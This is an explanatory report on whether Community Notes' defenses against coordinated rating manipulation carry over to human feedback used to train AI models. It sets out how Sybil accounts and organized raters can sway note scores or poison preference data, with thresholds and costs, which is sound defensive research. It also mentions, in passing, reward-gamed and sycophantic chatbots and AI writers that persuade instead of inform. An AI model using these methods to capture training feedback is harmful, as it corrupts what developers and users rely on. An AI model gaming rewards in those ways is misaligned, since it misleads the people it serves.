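# Whether social-media defenses against gaming carry over to crowd feedback used to train AI

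## How platforms and AI developers combine the judgments of many people

Online platforms and AI developers both ask large numbers of people for small judgments. A social network asks its users whether a fact-check is helpful, for example, and a chatbot developer asks people which of two replies is better. Combining many people's ratings or statements into one result is called aggregation. The result reaches far more people than took part, because the platform publishes a label that every reader of a post can see and the developer adjusts a model that answers everyone who uses it, so anyone with a stake in the outcome has a reason to try to steer it.

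Social platforms have built defenses against this kind of steering. Whether those defenses can also protect AI training depends on how the two systems differ, which is easiest to see by following one rating through each.

### One rating on a platform

In Community Notes, volunteers called contributors write short notes adding context to posts they find misleading, and other contributors rate those notes. X, then named Twitter, launched the program in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta announced its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025.

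To contribute to Community Notes, X users need six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record of following the rules (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). New contributors can only rate notes. X gives each of them a "rating impact" score, which rises when their rating matches the status a note eventually receives and falls when it does not. They can write notes only after the score reaches 5. This is a form of reputation, meaning weight or access that someone earns through a record of past contributions.

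*Community Notes*, Meta's guide to its program of that name, explains how contributors on Threads rate proposed notes. Contributors cannot change or withdraw a rating, and their ratings count only once they have submitted ten in all. Meta publishes a note when enough contributors who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, a requirement known as bridging. Meta then notifies the contributors who rated the note as helpful and the post's author, who cannot remove the note but can ask for a review by different contributors. The note stays up during the review and comes down if the reviewers find it unhelpful. For two weeks after publication, a note can also disappear and return as more ratings come in, and then its status locks.

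Community Notes often reverses its decision to display a note. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) analyzed 437,396 notes and about 35 million ratings from the period up to July 2024. Only a tenth of the notes were displayed, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status. Displaying a note prompted a surge of new ratings. Contributors with views similar to the note writer's tended to add support, while those with opposing views tended to add negative ratings. Outsiders can reconstruct this process because X publishes the algorithm and its data. The whole cycle takes hours or days. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one estimate that notes take 15 hours on average to appear and another of about 24 hours.

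### One rating of a chatbot's answer

When a chatbot user taps a thumbs-up, the user sees nothing change, but the developer saves the rating and the conversation around it. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps the conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train models on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if ChatGPT users rate a single reply, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if they have opted out.

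Records of this kind, called preference data, show which answers people preferred or marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict how likely an answer was to receive one. A model trained on preference data to score answers is called a reward model, and its scores guide the training of the main model.

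In the next stage, the main model wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the main model on the selected answer. Two more reward models, trained on the judgments of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. The team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. It then randomly assigned users to the three resulting chatbots and tested each on at least a million prompts. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3, so the users' feedback did affect the finished chatbot. But helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and a model pushed too hard toward hearts began ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

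The reinforcement-learning run took one to two days, so in a pipeline like Meta's, most of the delay between a rating and its effect probably comes from collecting data beforehand and testing afterward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those tests for ChatGPT: automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks, and a live comparison on a small share of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025, about one every ten weeks.

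Long delays are common in AI training but not necessary. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model into reward signals. Cursor retrains the model on these signals, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

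Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

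The probability that a judge picks A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 0.73 for scores of 2 and 1, and also for scores of 12 and 11.

The reward model learns its scores from the recorded choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

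If 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. If 20 more ratings arrive, all for B, the count becomes 73 to 47. The best-fitting gap shrinks to ln(73/47), or about 0.44, and the predicted share of people who prefer A drops from 73% to 61%. The formula has no term for who cast a vote, so 20 accounts controlled by one person move the score as far as 20 strangers would. A developer who wants to treat them differently has to do so before the ratings reach this step or change the formula.

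Developers seldom have a hundred votes on any one pair of answers when they train a reward model. They build the model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number. It can then use patterns in the answers people rated to score answers nobody has rated. A group that rates a few hundred answers can therefore shift the scores of many others.

The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the starting model. Lambert gives the standard objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times D. Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and the developer chooses β. A large β limits how much the reward can change the chatbot, whether or not the ratings behind it were honest. Other methods skip the reward model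 and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

Pooling comparisons in this way amounts to holding an election. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review work showing that common training objectives behave like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. They list robustness to strategic manipulation as one of the field's open problems.

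### Who gets asked, and how often

Developers collect judgments for training in three main ways. One is to gather the thumbs and hearts that ordinary users give for as long as the service runs, although any one user may rate only once. Users also choose what to rate. Han and colleagues found that hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. The team knew that some of the feedback was adversarial, but left it in the training data and relied on a separate safety score to limit its effect.

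Paid annotators work under closer supervision. A developer typically hires a data vendor, agrees with it on detailed written instructions, and receives comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with a price of around $500,000 at the smaller end. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Meta collected data in 14 stages for Llama 2. Collection repeats here too, but for a fixed term, and between batches the developer can compare one week's judgments with the next's and complain to the vendor.

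Some AI developers ask a sample of people which values a model should follow. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the choices. Researchers and an AI model then looked for places where the participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and drafted changes to it. Internal reviewers adopted some of these changes and deferred or rejected others, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The rankings did not feed directly into training, but the exercise still bears on it because the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, gives the company a shared framework for training and evaluation.

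An exercise like this comes close to one-off aggregation, in which people contribute only once and have no standing to lose. It was not a pure case, because Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal* that 685 of the original participants returned for a second round and, with 297 newcomers, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The second round tested whether criteria the crowd had written in the first could predict its later rankings. The main scoring formula weights each criterion by its average rating and by the number of people who rated it. It has no term for anyone's track record, so answering carefully in the first round gave returning participants no extra say in the second.

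### Gaming, Sybil accounts and captured feedback

People game a rating system when they rate, or get others to rate, to change the result rather than to give an honest judgment. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) documents a case on X in which a note disputing a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy gained helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account behind the original post then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its channel on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note as unhelpful. About 24 hours later, the note had lost its status. The timing suggests that the appeal caused the loss but does not prove it, because roughly three in ten displayed notes on X lose their status at some point. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

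The Telegram channel called on its subscribers, who could each cast a vote. A manipulator without followers can try to get as many votes by using Sybil accounts, which are run by one person or group but pass as separate people. The two methods call for different defenses, since checking that each account belongs to a separate person would stop Sybil accounts but not a channel's real subscribers.

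Either method can produce captured feedback, which is feedback that a coordinated group has supplied or steered so that the combined result serves the group's aim. The definition requires coordination. The Meta AI users who gave hearts to cheerful answers also pulled the model in a direction its developers had to correct, but each was reacting to their own conversation, and nobody had organized them.

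### What platform defenses lean on

A platform's defenses depend first on a lasting record of each contributor, such as X's rating-impact score. AI training might lack such a record because a developer may unlink ratings from the users who gave them, as Anthropic does, or may ask each person for feedback only once.

Visible outcomes also matter, because a reader who sees a bad note under a post can object to the note. In training, developers combine each rating with many others and with separate reward signals before it changes the billions of numbers that make up a model, so there may be no specific result to object to.

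Platforms also rely on quick reversal, since new ratings can take a note down within a day. Deleting a bad rating does not change a model already trained on it, so the developer may have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

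## Three answers to whether the defenses carry over

A developer that wants to protect training from captured feedback could copy the defenses that social-media platforms use. There are three plausible views on whether this would work: the defenses carry over, they don't, or only some do. Researchers have argued for parts of each view, usually while working on something else. This report assembles those parts into full arguments, so only the claims attributed to named researchers should be read as theirs.

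### The case that the defenses carry over

A developer that retrains often has many of a platform's advantages. Cursor's five-hour cycle is shorter than the usual wait for a note on X. Even a developer that updates every ten weeks or so, as OpenAI does, can leave captured feedback out of the next training run if it spots the problem. Chatbot users usually sign in to accounts, so a developer could keep a score for each user's ratings, as X does for its contributors. Paid annotators work for weeks at a time, long enough to build up a record. If this is right, developers can reuse defenses that platforms have already tested.

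Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that includes members of X's Community Notes staff, give the most detailed plan for doing so in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They proposed that language models write notes alongside people, that only people rate the notes, and that developers train the models on those ratings. They call the training method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

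The method builds on the formula that Community Notes uses to score notes, which predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is how helpful raters find notes in general, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when the note matches the rater's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, its appeal after the formula has accounted for generosity and viewpoint.

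Training would then go as follows:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note.
2. The note-writing model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts a rating from each kind of rater.
3. The developer puts the predicted ratings into the scoring formula and calculates the i_n that the note could expect.
4. That number becomes the reward, and training adjusts the writer to earn more of it.

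Suppose that 80 of 100 raters are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and 20 are at −1, with μ and i_u set to zero for simplicity. The reward model predicts that the larger group would give draft A 0.9 out of 1, that the smaller group would give it 0.1, and that both groups would give draft B 0.7. A has the higher plain average, 0.74 to 0.70. But in the scoring formula, A's ratings fit an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0.4, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. B's ratings fit an i_n of 0.7 and an f_n of 0. B therefore gets the larger reward, and still would if the larger group brought in another thousand like-minded raters.

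This protection depends on how accurately raters' viewpoints are estimated from their past ratings. Li and colleagues therefore also want platforms to verify that each account belongs to a different person, limit each account's influence, and detect groups that coordinate. They note that Community Notes systems already use such measures.

Their plan also requires people with different viewpoints to approve each note before X displays it, so they could reject slanted notes from a model trained on captured feedback. This safeguard is the hardest to transfer because a chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked.

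Li and colleagues concede that the method could go wrong even if nobody games it. A model that maximizes predicted helpfulness may learn to persuade instead of inform, and stronger models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. The model may also adopt a bland style that offends no one, so they suggest an extra reward for novelty. Human writers might lose interest, and too many machine-written notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them.

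### What AI note writers have done since

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the program and its largest participant, the Community Writer, which the company behind X built. One of the Community Writer's models is CN Grok, a version of the company's Grok model trained further on data about which notes people found helpful. This is the closest thing in operation to what Li and colleagues proposed, but the paper describes the training too generally to show whether the reward is the same. Other developers can copy the design more easily than the data, because X forbids them to use its content or API to train a foundation or frontier model.

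AI writers on X have to earn the right to publish notes. X checks a writer's 50 most recent submissions for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording. It then sets the writer's daily quota based on its hit rate over the previous 14 days. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all the writer's notes except those that few people rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Reputation can evidently be used to control AI writers, but the quota doesn't protect the ratings, which come from people and are what the training depends on.

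In June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes on X and wrote 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, reports that 18.0% of notes by AI writers reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. This comparison probably overstates the AI writers' advantage, because they work from lists of posts that users have already flagged.

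In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared notes from their own AI writer with notes people had written on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually arrived later and had less time to collect ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 to 0.18. The AI writer used off-the-shelf models that had not been trained on ratings, so the success of its notes is not evidence that such training works. Miller and colleagues measure the Community Writer as a whole, including its filters and a component that withdraws notes after poor early ratings, so their results don't isolate the effect of training either.

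Evidence on the risks is mixed. Among critical ratings in Li and Bakker's test, raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%). That is mildly reassuring, but raters would not mark an error that had persuaded them. Raters complained more often that an AI note was unnecessary, for example because it corrected a joke. People kept writing a steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, according to R Street Institute's data. Raters' time is scarcer. Miller and colleagues report that a note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, and that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

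A newer concern is that a few AI contributors write a large share of the notes. The news outlet Indicator found that eight of them wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. R Street Institute had warned that a few anonymous operators could game the system or give its notes a consistent slant. By June the largest operator was the company behind X, which now runs the rating system, trains a model on the ratings and submits that model's notes to be rated.

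The quota also affects which topics AI writers choose. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a researcher who has worked on several election cycles describes adding health notes to raise a bot's output. Notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odor did well, but notes on the safety of COVID vaccines got a hostile reception. R Street Institute's figures show a similar pattern, with 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment reaching helpful status, compared with 15.8% of those on politics.

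A model trained to maximize i_n would face a similar incentive. Bridging stops one side from pushing a note through alone, but it also lets either side block one. A blocked note leaves a single post without a note on the platform, but in training, blocking could teach the model to avoid the subject, which an organized group could exploit.

X has also tried a form of feedback that requires no model training. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. X tells contributors whether their suggestions were accepted. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined 19,146 of these notes and found that feedback generally made them more helpful. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy.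 But the notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a shortage of ratings seems to be a main reason.

### The case that they do not carry over

Collaborative Notes can keep outcomes visible and reversible because each suggestion affects a single note, whereas training feedback affects a whole model. The argument that the platform defenses don't carry over starts from that difference.

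Reputation deters cheating because contributors who cheat lose influence later. Someone who taps a thumbs-down once, or joins a single exercise on values, has no future influence to lose. X gives new contributors little influence until they have proved themselves. When people give feedback only once, every contributor is new, so a developer who applied the same rule would give little weight to anyone's feedback.

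The effect of the feedback also comes late and is hard to see. A slanted reward model might show up only as a small shift across thousands of answers, none of which looks wrong alone. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make part of this argument. They write that training on human comparisons is usually not robust to manipulation, since a resourceful outsider could bribe the people who make the comparisons. They also call the influence of any one comparison on a model's output "very opaque". They make these claims to motivate their own proposal and did not test them.

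A group that captures a reward model could also affect more people than one that gets a note removed. Removing a note affects the readers of one post, but a captured reward model could affect every user until the developer replaces it, including on subjects that the group never rated. A platform can tolerate losing some disputes over single notes, whereas a developer may have only one chance to catch the problem before release.

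This case is strong against one-off aggregation and weaker against a service that collects feedback continuously. It also understates the obstacles between a rating and a released model. Meta used separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI tests its models before release. A small group's ratings may have little effect among a million others. The opacity that hinders the developer also hinders the attacker. The Telegram channel that turned its subscribers against a note on X could see the note disappear and use the method again. A group that rates chatbot answers may wait weeks for a new model and still not know whether its ratings had any effect.

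### The case that some of them do

A compromise is to sort the defenses by whether they require a record of past ratings, as X's rating-impact score does. Without such a record, the developer can still check that each account belongs to a different person, choose participants at random, and limit how many judgments each may give. The developer can also use a strategyproof rule, which combines reports in a way that leaves nobody better off for misreporting what they think. All of these work from the first day, even if the collection lasts only one day. Random selection would have weakened the Telegram appeal, because few of the channel's subscribers would have received an invitation.

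An and Du warn that a rule a computer learns from data may appear to leave no way to gain by lying, but then fail once someone searches harder for one.

Bridging is hard to place. Community Notes uses a history of ratings to identify people who usually disagree. A group that meets once has no such history, but a developer could estimate people's viewpoints from answers they give on the same day, if each person judges enough of the same items. It is unclear whether the handful of prompts that each participant judged in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* would be enough. A participant could also pose as a member of the other side with no earlier record to contradict them.

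### What proposals to collect public values say about manipulation

Projects that ask the public what AI should value are a natural test of this partial answer, because people typically take part only once. Klingefjord and colleagues list six requirements for such a project. One is robustness, meaning that a resourceful third party should find it hard to influence the result.

Their own method produces a graph of values, called a moral graph. A chatbot interviews participants about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when responding. It turns the answers into a short description of a value. Participants then read stories about people who move from one value to another, and vote on whether the person has become wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gains a link between the two values. A ranking method first developed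 for web pages then picks out the values the links favor.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the interview makes manipulation harder because people can pick up a slogan from a speech, but they can describe in detail what a value leads them to notice only if they have lived by it. They tried the method on 500 Americans and used a language model to grade how ideological each person's opening message was. People who began with slogans were just as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about.

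That result shows that people with strong opinions accepted the process, but not that the process withstands people who want to cheat. Klingefjord and colleagues say they considered only well-meaning participants and left hackers and sophisticated bad actors for later work. Their argument about lived experience has also weakened since 2024, because a participant can now ask a language model to invent the details. The organizers also have influence through the stories about people becoming wiser, which GPT-4 wrote. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway a vote.

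The moral graph offers one defense that ordinary preference data lacks. People can read it before anyone trains a model on it, and can trace each winning value back to the participants who expressed it. People could therefore challenge a captured result while it was still easy to fix.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) address manipulation by outsiders more directly. They argue that AI and the institutions around it should follow what people value, and that free text is a poor way to record those values. If someone submits "Family Values", the phrase might stand for a considered position or merely signal loyalty to a group. They write that a system that cannot tell the difference is open to "ideological capture by whoever controls the framing." They propose restricting what counts as a value, for instance by requiring a link to a real choice or practice. They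 say this approach is still mostly theoretical. It would also give considerable power to whoever wrote the restrictions.

Collective constitutions use free text of this kind. Klingefjord and colleagues describe one that Anthropic published in 2023, for which participants proposed principles on the deliberation website Polis and voted on one another's proposals. The organizers favored principles with support across different clusters of voters, which amounts to bridging without a long history. Edelman and colleagues list this project among those in which ideological markers often crowd out personal values. Klingefjord and colleagues object instead that the winning principles are vague, citing "The AI should be fun" as an example.

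The two criticisms are compatible, since a method that filters out divisive slogans may be left with statements nobody objects to. Li and colleagues worry that AI-written notes could become bland in the same way. A faction would gain little from getting a vague principle adopted, but the people who interpret it for training have a lot of discretion.

### The facts that divide the three answers

Much of the disagreement turns on questions that evidence could settle:

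- How often do organized groups defeat the defenses on the platforms themselves? If they succeed easily on Community Notes, there is less worth carrying over.
- Do the people who supply training feedback come back under the same identity, and often enough for a developer to learn whom to trust? The case for carrying over depends on this most.
- How much protection can a developer get from the choice of participants and the rule for combining their answers, with no history at all? The partial answer needs it to be substantial.
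- How much captured feedback does it take to change a model, and would the change show up in tests before release? If a small amount is enough and the tests miss it, the case against gains a great deal.
- Once a model is in use, can its developer find the feedback behind a bad behavior and remove its influence? Late discovery matters less if the repair is quick and complete.
- What would a group gain by capturing a model, and what would it have to spend? A weak defense may be good enough if an attack costs more than it is worth.

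## How well Community Notes withstands coordinated voting

X publishes both the ratings and the code behind Community Notes, so researchers can add attackers' ratings to real or simulated data, rerun the algorithm and see which notes change status. Their experiments show that a small group can change the status of some notes, mainly those already close to the threshold for display. The experiments also suggest that keeping a good note from being shown is easier than getting a bad one shown.

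### How the rating model treats one-sided support

X's algorithm records a rating as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". It predicts each rating with the formula that Li and colleagues borrowed for training AI note writers:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

On X, the general level of ratings, μ, is about 0.17, and the rater's generosity, i_u, adds another 0.17 on average. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints, f_u · f_n, accounts for partisan support. X displays a note when its helpfulness score, i_n, passes 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that f_n lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

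Nobody tells the algorithm who leans which way. It works out all the values together, by making this total as small as possible over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

The squared difference grows as predictions get further from the actual votes, and the other terms grow with the size of the values. Because the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, the algorithm attributes votes to a shared viewpoint, rather than to the note, wherever that viewpoint can explain them.

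*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation for a single note more simply, as fitting a straight line. Each point on the plot is a rating, minus μ and i_u, set against the rater's viewpoint. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at the middle of the viewpoint scale is i_n. The score is therefore roughly the rating expected from someone with no leaning.

Take a note with 70 ratings, which is close to the average on X. With average raters, a "helpful" vote is worth 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 and a "not helpful" vote −0.34. If the raters' own values stay fixed, the formula gives these results:

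| Who rates the note | f_n | i_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 raters at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| 35 at +0.5 and 35 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 35 at +0.5 "helpful", 35 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 0.89 | 0.14 | No |
| 70 at +0.5 and 4 at −0.4, all "helpful" | 0.39 | 0.42 | Yes |

Seventy unanimous votes from one side leave the note's intercept, i_n, well short of 0.40, because a sloping line fits them with a smaller penalty than a high one. More votes from the same side hardly raise i_n, which never passes 0.29 however many raters join at +0.5.

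Four votes from the other side are enough to get the note displayed. X intended bridging to work this way, since a vote from someone unlikely to support a note is better evidence that it's helpful than another vote from someone likely to support it. But anyone who can pass for the other side gains the same influence.

Coordinated raters need less disguise to block a note than to promote one. When the two sides rate in equal numbers, the note's score, i_n, is the average adjusted vote divided by 1.15. If support is unanimous at first, the score falls to 0.40 once a fifth of the raters switch to "not helpful", whichever side they are on. Two-fifths of one side can therefore block a note that everyone else rates helpful.

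Bridging is stricter than a majority vote. By January 2025, raters had marked notes as helpful in 59.7% of 126.9 million ratings, but only 7.9% of notes had helpful status.

### The layers around the core model

X scores notes in two rounds, and only raters who have proved reliable count in the second. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's documentation, gives the formula for a rater's reliability:

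(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings the person has made, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many notes the person rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. X requires a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings in total. Someone who matched the outcome in 21 of 30 valid ratings scores 0.70 and passes. A single "helpful" vote for an abusive note would cut that score to 0.37.

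A rating counts toward a rater's record only if it was made before the outcome was known and within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X releases its rating data after that. Otherwise, anyone could build a perfect record by copying old results. The filter also drops people who have written fewer than five helpful notes for every unhelpful one.

The filter compares raters with a verdict that raters produced, so a record of agreement shows honesty only as long as most raters are honest. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) raises a related worry that contributors may vote with the expected majority to protect their rating-impact score, which X uses to decide who may write notes.

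Selvam and colleagues describe several further safeguards. Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts whose voting patterns are suspiciously alike. X can then discard their ratings, or rescore notes without them to see which scores change. Another check rescores each note without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds the note for more ratings if its score is then too low. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) supports that precaution by showing that removing the most active raters from X's production pipeline changed the set of notes in every status category.

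X also requires at least four "helpful" votes from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. If many raters attach critical tags to a note, such as a complaint about missing sources, the score it needs to be displayed rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

Finally, X delays every note that qualifies for display by at least 30 minutes while it collects more ratings, according to documentation it updated in March 2025. The delay can extend to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will later lose its status. Since the update, that model's inputs have also included whether the ratings arrived in a burst, as they might after an appeal to followers.

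### How many bad raters the system can absorb

Truong and colleagues measured what happens when a fixed share of the crowd votes in bad faith. Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so they simulated notes and raters whose true values they had set. Each simulated data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the same mix of busy and occasional raters as on X. They ran X's published code on this data and checked which notes it would display.

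The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where 2,000 raters each judged the same 2,000 notes, it displayed all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it failed to display around 40% of them, and over 80% when raters also differed widely in generosity. This is probably partly because the algorithm can place raters on a common scale more reliably when they have judged the same notes.

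The team then had some raters judge poor notes honestly but vote down any note good enough to display. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system displayed only unhelpful notes, even though these raters did not coordinate.

Raters who targeted only notes of one leaning had to make up a larger share of all raters, about 20%, to suppress them. Helpful notes of that leaning then disappeared, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarized or judged mostly notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

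Truong and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the reliability filter. The filter removes nearly all the bad raters when their share is below the critical level. Once they exceed that level, they change so many outcomes that their votes match the official results, so the filter keeps them.

The paper's supplement reports a repeat of the experiment with the filter switched off, and the results hardly changed. The filter's failure therefore looks more like a result of the breakdown than its cause. In the coordinated attacks, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even when it also caught many of the attackers.

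The core formula offers another explanation. A note with unanimous support from both sides scores 0.57, only 0.17 above the 0.40 threshold. As the worked example showed, a fifth of the votes can eliminate that margin, and notes with weaker support have a smaller one. The match with the 20% figure is only suggestive, because the real algorithm also re-estimates the raters' values.

The simulation is limited because it gives people a single dimension of bias, as X's model does, and assumes a rule for how honest people vote. Its results reflect the core model and the reliability filter, not the full set of safeguards that Selvam and colleagues describe. The critical share of 12% would be about 138,000 of the 1.15 million raters in X's data. But for a group that wants to influence one note, its share of that note's raters matters more, and 12% of 70 ratings is eight or nine accounts.

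### How few accounts can fake agreement

Selvam and colleagues studied this smaller kind of attack, running all their experiments offline. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X.

In one scenario, a single attacker controls a set of Sybil accounts. The accounts first build up rating histories that make them look like people with different viewpoints, and then all support the same note. The algorithm treats this as agreement among people who usually disagree. In a simulation, 100 such accounts each rated 100 notes and ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale.

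The team then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift each over the threshold. The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten, both when the accounts giving those ratings were within the range the simulation had reached and when they could be anywhere on the full scale.

| Notes with a starting score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
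|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the line for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the line for display) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that coordinated voting could rescue 10.7% of notes below the median. That figure assumes more extreme accounts than the simulation produced, so 7.0% is the better estimate of what the team demonstrated. Coordinated voting could not rescue any note that raters had clearly rejected. Middling notes are vulnerable because a few votes from apparent opponents can decide the outcome.

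The analysis also found a flaw in the core model that sometimes lets a "not helpful" vote raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note so far sits close together on one side of the scale and likes it. If someone further out on the same side dislikes it, the fitted line tilts steeply, which raises its height at the middle of the scale and therefore the note's score. A platform that publishes scores from a model like this can't assume that every vote moves a score in the expected direction.

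Selvam and colleagues estimate that moving one note costs $30.50. Ten accounts cost $3 each for a month of prepaid phone service, because X requires a verified number. Ten votes cost about 5 cents each in labor, and the computing needed to plan them costs almost nothing.

That estimate is probably too low for a first attempt. X requires accounts to be six months old, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. The estimate also leaves out the labor of building rating histories. At 5 cents a rating, 100 ratings on each of ten accounts would add $50. Even so, the whole attack would cost around $230, and the attacker could reuse the accounts.

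The other safeguards should begin to matter when an attacker reuses accounts. Correlated-rater detection can pick up accounts that keep voting together, and heavy use may put them among the most active 0.1%. The requirement for votes from both sides adds much less protection, since the attacker has already prepared accounts on both sides. Selvam and colleagues calculated their percentages for the core model, without any of these safeguards or the honest ratings that a note attracts once it is displayed.

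### Rechecking scores on ratings that X asked for

The attack depends on attackers being able to choose which notes they rate. Most of the obvious remedies would not limit that choice and would make the site worse for honest users. Stricter identity checks exclude some honest users, and a higher threshold for showing notes delays good ones. Adding more dimensions to the viewpoint scale could lead the algorithm to count agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humor or style as agreement across viewpoints.

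X instead adopted a check based on whether it had asked for a rating. Contributors often rate notes they happen to see, but X also requests ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. The algorithm now calculates a second score from only the requested ratings, and X does not display the note if this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings.

Selvam and colleagues estimate the benefit by supposing that X invites a random 1% of contributors to rate each note. An attacker would then need about 1,000 accounts, instead of ten, to get ten votes from invited contributors, which raises the cost from $30.50 to roughly $3,000. Honest contributors can still rate any note they like, so X does not lose their ratings.

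The hundredfold increase was calculated for an ideal random sample, not measured on X's filter. X's actual protection depends on how it chooses whom to notify and how many of them respond. If few respond, ratings from a handful of attackers could make up a large part of the second score.

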